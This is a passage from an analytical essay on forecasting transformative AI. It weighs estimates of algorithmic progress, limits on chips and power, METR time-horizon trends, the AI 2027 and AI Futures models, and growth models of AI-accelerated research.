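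This method assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good algorithms. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and if they also use different amounts of computing power, the fit can attribute progress to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho now calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

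The fit also assumes that a better algorithm reduces the computation needed by the same factor in small and huge training runs. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents *α* and *β* changed over time, and these predicted the data nearly as well. The historical data therefore could not settle whether this assumption holds, and testing it required experiments.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with modern components swapped for older ones to measure how much extra computation each change required. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which processes a whole passage at once. Multiplying the separate gains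 would have given a factor of 21.7, so improvements overlap more than forecasters tend to assume.

That left a factor of thousands in measured progress unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The advantage was about 8× at one level of accuracy and 29× at a higher level that took more computation to reach. Extending the two curves to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352×. Developers gained another 3.7× by balancing model size and data better, which also matters more in large runs, and 2.6× from everything else. These gains multiply to about 3,400×, compared with the 22,000× Ho and colleagues found for the same period. Someone training at a very small scale of 10¹⁶ operations gained only about 20× from the same years of research, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives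 over a decade.

If this is right, much of the 3× in the effective compute calculation comes from using more computing power, so it is not an independent trend and would shrink if training runs stopped growing. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word, with two older designs. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

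However, the experiments are small. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves across five orders of magnitude, and a slight error in their slope would change the estimate greatly. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and all other developments since 2023. Epoch AI adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, an improvement that gains from scale do not explain well.

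*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but questions its implications. In the usual model, capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. At the opposite extreme, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute increases. Gundlach's results rule out the usual model. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew such runs were coming, and they might have looked for different ones if chips had been scarce. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress.

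Better data is another explanation for the fast measured progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) made this case first, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested it. Patel and Han paired training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as using 12× the computation, and better recipes as much as using 3.7×. Improving both together was equivalent to about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so improvements overlapped here too. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data probably matters less for large models, and that much research on recipes made huge training runs possible, a benefit their test doesn't capture.

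Some estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One reply to the forum version points out that a few wasteful models drive the result, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for weaker methods. Latecomers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which saves them a great deal of computation but does not help whoever builds the large model. The rate of catching up is therefore a poor guide to the rate of progress at the frontier.

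Ho's current best guess, which includes gains after pretraining, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If training compute keeps growing at 5×, the rival estimates imply the following:

| Gain from algorithms and data per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 8× | 6.7 years |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 15× | 5.1 years |
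| 10× (Epoch AI) | 50× | 3.5 years |

The highest estimate here is more than six times the lowest, but the waiting time changes by a factor of less than two. Growth in training compute accounts for much of the result in every row, so it matters a great deal how long that growth can last.

### How much further the inputs can grow

Part of the growth so far has come from taking larger shares of chip production and computing power, which cannot go on indefinitely. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced production to mobile phones. AI chips now take up about half of it, according to 80,000 Hours, so after one more doubling, output could grow only as fast as TSMC can build new factories. The top laboratories' computing power has also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI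 compute* points out that once these laboratories hold most of that supply, their growth will be tied to total production. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and already uses most of it, so its share cannot keep rising as it has.

Individual training runs have been growing 5× a year, while new capacity grows 2.5×, so the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power roughly doubles every year. At those rates, if the largest run used 2% of the supply today, the largest run would need all of it in under six years.

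New capacity was growing about 6× a year in 2023, before it slowed to the current 2.5×. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since then, but says this is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Growth in the largest data centres may also slow. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site gets there first, the record would be doubling only every eleven months or slightly less.

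Electricity is the limit people mention most. 80,000 Hours estimates that if AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%. Utilities would have to build many power stations, which local opposition or a shortage of electricians could delay. But electricity is only a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. A gigawatt data centre, which draws as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. A shortage of power may therefore delay the growth of AI for some years without stopping it.

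**Chip production** is harder to speed up. Factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip output by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by only about 50% a year. An AI processor also needs fast memory, which three companies supply, and a packaging step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Shortages of either can leave finished processors waiting. Packaging lines are quicker to build than chip factories, but memory makers also need lithography machines and compete with TSMC for some of them.

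Training data could also run short. Training runs are growing much faster than the internet, and Patel and Han note that most of the progress they measured came from choosing better subsets of the same collection of web pages, which they call "consumption of a finite stock". Developers now generate much of their data. For example, a model attempts many mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the correct solutions become training material for the next model. This works where a program can check the answer, but much less well for business strategy or running a project over several months. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

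MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the biggest training runs could grow by another factor of 10,000, probably within ten years, before power and other limits stopped further growth. Over ten years, that would average 2.5× a year, half the recent rate.

### What slower growth would do to the dates

80,000 Hours argues that these limits make the next few years decisive. Computing power and the number of AI researchers have both been growing exponentially, but neither can keep doing so for much longer. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and the pool of people who can do this work is limited. So between about 2028 and 2032, either AI becomes useful enough to pay for its own expansion and do a good part of the research, or progress slows. If AI that can contribute substantially to AI research hasn't arrived by then, it becomes less likely to arrive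 in any given later year. 80,000 Hours gives roughly a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes, and says that these numbers could easily move by 25 points.

How much a slowdown in the growth of training compute would matter depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, which is disputed. If training compute grew 1.5× a year instead of 5× but algorithms still improved 3× a year, effective compute would grow 4.5× a year instead of 15×, and progress that used to take two years would take 3.6. If algorithmic gains came entirely from scale, they would slow in proportion, to about 1.3× a year. Effective compute would then only double each year, and the same progress would take nearly eight years. The truth probably lies between these extremes. 80,000 Hours gives three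 to five years if only computing power slows and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slows as well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for some of this. Their conservative scenario assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with growth in computing power, which reduces growth in effective compute to about 5× a year. A slowdown of this size therefore doesn't refute their claim, but it makes the outcome depend more on how much computing power AI needs to take over most AI research, which Cotra's anchors did not establish. If AI needs only ten times today's effective compute, it will reach that point before any of these limits matters much, but if it needs a billion times as much, the limits could add decades.

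The limits themselves are also uncertain. Estimates of what ASML or the power industry can deliver assume roughly normal spending, but trillions of dollars in AI revenue would give suppliers reason to invest far more. In 2024 many people thought that progress from larger pretraining runs was ending, and progress continued through reinforcement learning instead. But a new training method can get around a shortage of text much more easily than a shortage of lithography machines.

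### Investment as a cause and as a bet

AI companies spend revenue on chips, use the chips to make better models, and earn more revenue from those models. This loop has driven much of the growth so far, and it is why investors tolerate spending that current sales cannot justify. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. In autumn 2026, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $100 billion a year at the current rate. The two figures don't cover the same firms, since cloud providers also use these data centres for other customers, but the gap shows how much of the spending depends on future growth.

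Companies would need trillions of dollars to increase training compute another hundredfold. 80,000 Hours calculates that AI revenue could reach $10 trillion around 2030 if it keeps growing at its recent pace. That is nearly a tenth of today's world output, and 80,000 Hours supposes that AI earning that much would be able to do most remote work. The forecast that companies can afford the chips therefore depends partly on the AI that the chips are supposed to produce. This can work because each round of growth can pay for the next, but a disappointing generation of models would cut both revenue growth and investment, which would make the following generation disappointing too.

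So far, the market has shown more signs of shortage than of glut. The rental price of an AI chip normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. High prices indicate that customers want more computing power now, but they provide little evidence about demand in 2029, when many of the data centres now being planned will open. A recession, a war over Taiwan or a regulatory crackdown could also cut off investment, regardless of demand.

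If spending stopped growing, the effect would take some time to show. Installed chips would keep working, and richer companies could buy the data centres of bankrupt ones. If annual chip deliveries stayed at their present level instead of growing 2.5× a year, the world's total computing power would still grow about 1.9× in the first year, because the existing stock is only about as large as one year's deliveries. Growth would drop to 1.5× in the second year and 1.3× in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

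## Extrapolating what AI systems can do

More chips and better algorithms matter to the forecast only if they make AI systems more capable, so many forecasters extrapolate capabilities directly. Most of them start with METR's chart of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly post the chart.

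### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a file of typed commands) from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every answer.

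METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. AI agents, which are models with tools such as a command line, then tried each task about eight times.

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve. It gives the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*:

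chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. Closing a fourfold gap takes two doublings of the time horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, at the original rate of progress, AI therefore needs about 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length.

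The horizon measures only how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work unattended. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

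### How fast the horizon is growing

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days).

They also suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, and later estimates agree. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then expanded the collection to 228 tasks and got 89 days for the period since 2024. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so some of that speed came from the new tasks. The revision lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35%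 and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger revision, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Growth has stayed exponential on tasks that a computer can check, and the chart's doubling time is four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling times usually given for the period since 2024 therefore range from three to four months, about half the doubling time since 2019.

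### From a day to a year

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. It is a good starting point for extrapolation because METR warned that the tasks it was using then could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so a year is about 2,000 hours. From 12 hours, a month-long task is 3.8 doublings away and a year-long task is 7.4 doublings away. The dates for 80% success assume two more doublings.

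| Milestone | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | April 2028 | May 2027 | January 2027 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | June 2029 | January 2028 | July 2027 |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | May 2030 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | July 2031 | March 2029 | June 2028 |

The slowest and fastest rates give dates 15 months apart for month-long tasks at 50% success, and almost two and a half years apart for year-long tasks. The starting figure is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With a doubling every four months, AI systems would reach year-long tasks in September 2027 if they started from the top of that interval and in December 2028 if they started from the bottom.

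Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she already thought this was much too low, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

The year-long rows are also the hardest to check. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task, which for a single year-long task would mean four years of paid work. METR also can't build a long task out of short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. In a true year-long task, each step depends on what went wrong before, and very few such tasks have an answer that a computer can score.

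### Objections to the chart

Until the November update, the chart was based on very few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 took eight hours or more, and none took longer than 30. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR argues that any resulting errors affect all models alike. If the long tasks happen to be easy, every horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the line hardly changes.

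Independent work supports this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler reran the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the slope as well.

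The choice of curve has a modest effect on the projected dates. In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) found that an agent's failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, which raises its 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. This would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 8 and delay the dates for 50% success in the four-month column by about two and a half months. The alternatives raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would bring the dates for 80% success in the same column forward by up to four months.

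Equal multiples of task length may not be equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take people. They found that tasks hardly get harder between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

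This may exaggerate the speed-up of 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had about an hour, so much of that jump crossed the easy stretch. But it cannot explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, all of which was above 30 minutes. In just under a year, the horizon grew twelvefold, doubling about every three months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

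The most important objection for the larger argument is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They come with full instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company and have answers that a computer can check. In one test, Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintain METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. METR's *Notes* also supports the objection, reporting that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

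METR accepts most of this. Its researchers suggest thinking of the horizon in terms of work given to a new hire or freelancer. They add that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. But they argue that the trend still holds. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If horizons on real work are always ten times shorter than on the chart, AI would reach a given horizon on real work only 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months if horizons double every four months.

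The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is much larger than that and is growing. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on work inside the companies. At 80% success, he puts the horizon implied by benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times Google's. He estimates that by September the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work.

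These ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from another index, not measured by METR, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. The ratios also depend on whose time is counted, and the difference between contractors and maintainers alone could account for a good part of a 33-fold gap. These problems don't explain why the gap would widen, though, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. Five months of data from one company can't show whether this will continue. If it does, METR's defence fails, because a constant discount only delays the predicted dates, while a growing one changes the slope of the trend.

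Even if time horizons could be measured perfectly, forecasters would still have to judge how long a horizon a given milestone requires. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, he and his colleagues wrote that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

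### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. Any single benchmark is informative for only a few years, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI joins many benchmarks together by assuming that a model's expected score depends on the difference between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

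The number *α* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can estimate capabilities and difficulties together. Chess ratings similarly use common opponents to rank players who have never met. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

On this scale, the best available model improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats this as a check on METR's chart, because a different method found a similar acceleration at about the same time. The faster pace has continued. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, about a year after GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

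The two measures are not fully independent. AI companies have concentrated on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers during training, and benchmark designers favour the same subjects for the same reason. The benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that three of the four benchmarks Epoch AI had enough information to grade in October were flawed.

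Epoch AI's scale also has no natural unit. Anyone who has worked for two hours understands what a two-hour task is, but nobody knows what a gain of 15 points means in practice. Epoch AI could stretch or compress the upper part of the scale, adjust the formula to match and fit the same scores equally well, but the acceleration would look larger or smaller. The claim that progress became "twice as fast" therefore depends on the choice of scale. A single score can also hide differences between models. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 overall and reaches 170 in mathematics, but it trails 164 to 167 in software engineering.

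### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast to use METR's chart. It tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that year the most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the underlying timelines model, which forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that does the work of the best engineers faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

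The argument that followed was mostly about the shape of the trend. Besides ordinary exponential growth, the model gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. The sum of this endless series is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

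The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of its length today, whether that is an hour or a second.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. He argued that general reasons to expect acceleration did not justify this particular curve, and that the curve did not fit METR's past data. Traced back from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 using the numbers above, the curve reaches GPT-2's two seconds in early 2016, three years before GPT-2 existed. He also objected that the simulations varied the model's numbers but largely kept its basic form. The spread of dates therefore reflected uncertainty about the numbers but little of the uncertainty about the form.

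Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the faster-than-exponential curve. He argued that if AI can eventually do any task that people can, however long, its horizon becomes infinite at some finite level of skill. Steady doubling never makes the horizon infinite, so growth has to speed up at some stage. He also thought an explicit model with known faults was better than an intuition nobody could inspect.

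Lifland's argument is good, but it leaves open when the speed-up begins and how strong it is, and the forecast depends on both. In the group's later model, changing how quickly doubling times shorten can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The data so far cannot distinguish the accelerating curve from steady doubling every four months. Starting from o3's horizon in April 2025, the accelerating curve gives 9.7 hours for February 2026 and steady doubling gives 10.4. METR measured about 12, with an interval that easily includes both.

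### Why the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

Around the end of 2025, the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need and simulates when developers will reach that amount, accounting for the help AI gives to research along the way. Its first forecasts were later than those of *AI 2027*, mainly because it projected less help from AI before AI could take over all coding. During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again.

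| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the large shift in April. They had switched to METR's expanded set of tasks and added newly tested models, and both changes pointed to faster doubling. Revenue from coding agents was also growing very quickly. Part of METR's faster trend came from the new tasks, so the shift reflected a change in measurement as well as new evidence about AI.

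The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagree about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030. Lifland's reached 90% only in October 2070, although both use the same model and read the same evidence.

By then Lifland and colleagues no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone, so they added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the engineers at those companies. Uplift gives a clearer threshold because people disagree less about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about what time horizon it would have.

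A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method projects the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

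The most doubtful part of the extrapolation is now its starting point rather than its endpoint. A METR study had found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. The growth rate is also uncertain, because it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, this means a doubling about every two months, but Kokotajlo settled on five months after allowing for an unusually strong model and the opinions of colleagues.

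All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent forecasts would provide, because the same few people chose the settings and the success of coding agents drives the horizons, the uplift and much of the revenue. If coding turns out to be unusually easy to automate, all three methods would err in the same direction about other kinds of work. In November, the group changed its dates again in response to METR's findings about Anthropic.

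### A test on real work

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can do its employees' jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how six models performed on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the background material themselves, as an employee would. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

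A second round in November included their successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two scored about the same on the capabilities index. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and were poor at picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

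Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful AI systems are. Designers set a benchmark's difficulty according to what earlier models could do rather than what a job demands. They also choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers then sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmark.

Eleven tasks at one small research organisation are a narrow sample, and Epoch AI's standard is demanding. Work that scores 82% can be worth a lot of money if a person can fix the rest in less time than it would take to start from nothing. But someone still has to spend time checking and fixing it, so the AI makes the employee faster without replacing them. The claim that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade requires AI that can do most research without waiting for people.

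If this gap comes mainly from unreliability and trouble finding the right files, the next few doublings may close it, and the delay would be a year or two. The models' preference for their own inferior work is more worrying for anyone who extrapolates from benchmarks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Much of AI researchers' work is choosing what to try next and recognising a good result, and METR's original chart contains almost no such tasks.

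## Models in which AI speeds up research

A trend in capabilities may suggest when AI could do most research, but not how fast research would go after that. Forecasters estimate that speed with growth models, which economists developed to explain how research effort turns into technical progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use one to calculate how much faster science as a whole would progress with AI researchers in the workforce. Others use almost the same equation to ask whether AI could keep improving its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

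### A century in a decade, step by step

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimated the growth of this effort in early 2025 from two trends. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5× a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about 10× a year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or word fragments) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Together, the two trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally capable copies each year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

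As long as AI contributes little to research, its fast growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI reaches parity, meaning it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, total effort grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

To convert effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 because researchers active at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse take *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4 from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Progress is steady when growth in effort offsets the growing difficulty, and its rate is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate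 of effort. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes about 600 times the original research effort. Effort first has to rise 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find. Ten years of such growth multiply effort by another 29, which makes the total increase equivalent to roughly one doubling a year.

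Even the conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop, has research effort growing 5× a year, because the computing power for running AI still doubles every year and algorithms still improve 2.5× a year. Over a decade, research effort grows about ten-million-fold. The equation implies that technology then becomes about 50 times as productive, a gain that would take more than 300 years at 1.25% a year.

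Several of the growth figures are less reliable than they look. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human effort, which they get by dividing AI's annual growth of 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) by human growth of 4%. But AI effort doubles only about 80 times as often, every 2.6 months compared with every 18 years for human effort. They also count all gains in computing and software as growth in AI effort, but don't count human researchers' better tools as growth in human effort.

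The tenfold yearly fall in running costs is also doubtful. The price example relies on a single benchmark, and a small model can do well on a benchmark by learning from a larger model's outputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the figure by assuming that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote they derive a weaker relationship, in which halving the cost takes four times as much effective training compute. By that calculation, costs fall about 3.2× a year and AI research effort grows 8× a year instead of 25×. The trends also depend on each other, since companies would buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving.

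Still, a century of progress in a decade needs growth of only about 2× a year, and none of these corrections lowers growth that far. A weaker point in the conservative scenario is its assumption that algorithms keep improving after training runs stop growing. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of that improvement came from scale. Without any help from algorithms, chips would multiply research effort by about 1,000 in a decade. That would be enough in the basic model, but MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000 because research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments. If physical inputs make up 30% of research and do not grow, the steps above give a requirement of about 7,000. On these more pessimistic assumptions, the decade would fall short of a century of progress.

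All of this depends on the model's assumption that AI systems match human researchers. If an AI system cannot choose a good research question, a million copies of it may not do the work of even one good researcher.

### When software improvements feed on themselves

Suppose now that AI does all the research on AI and that nobody adds chips. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling *A* halves the computation needed for the same result. The equation keeps its form:

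growth rate of *A* ∝ (research effort)^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing effort with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next come sooner, causing a software intelligence explosion. If *λ* is smaller, progress continues but slows. Researchers usually write the condition for an explosion as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β*.

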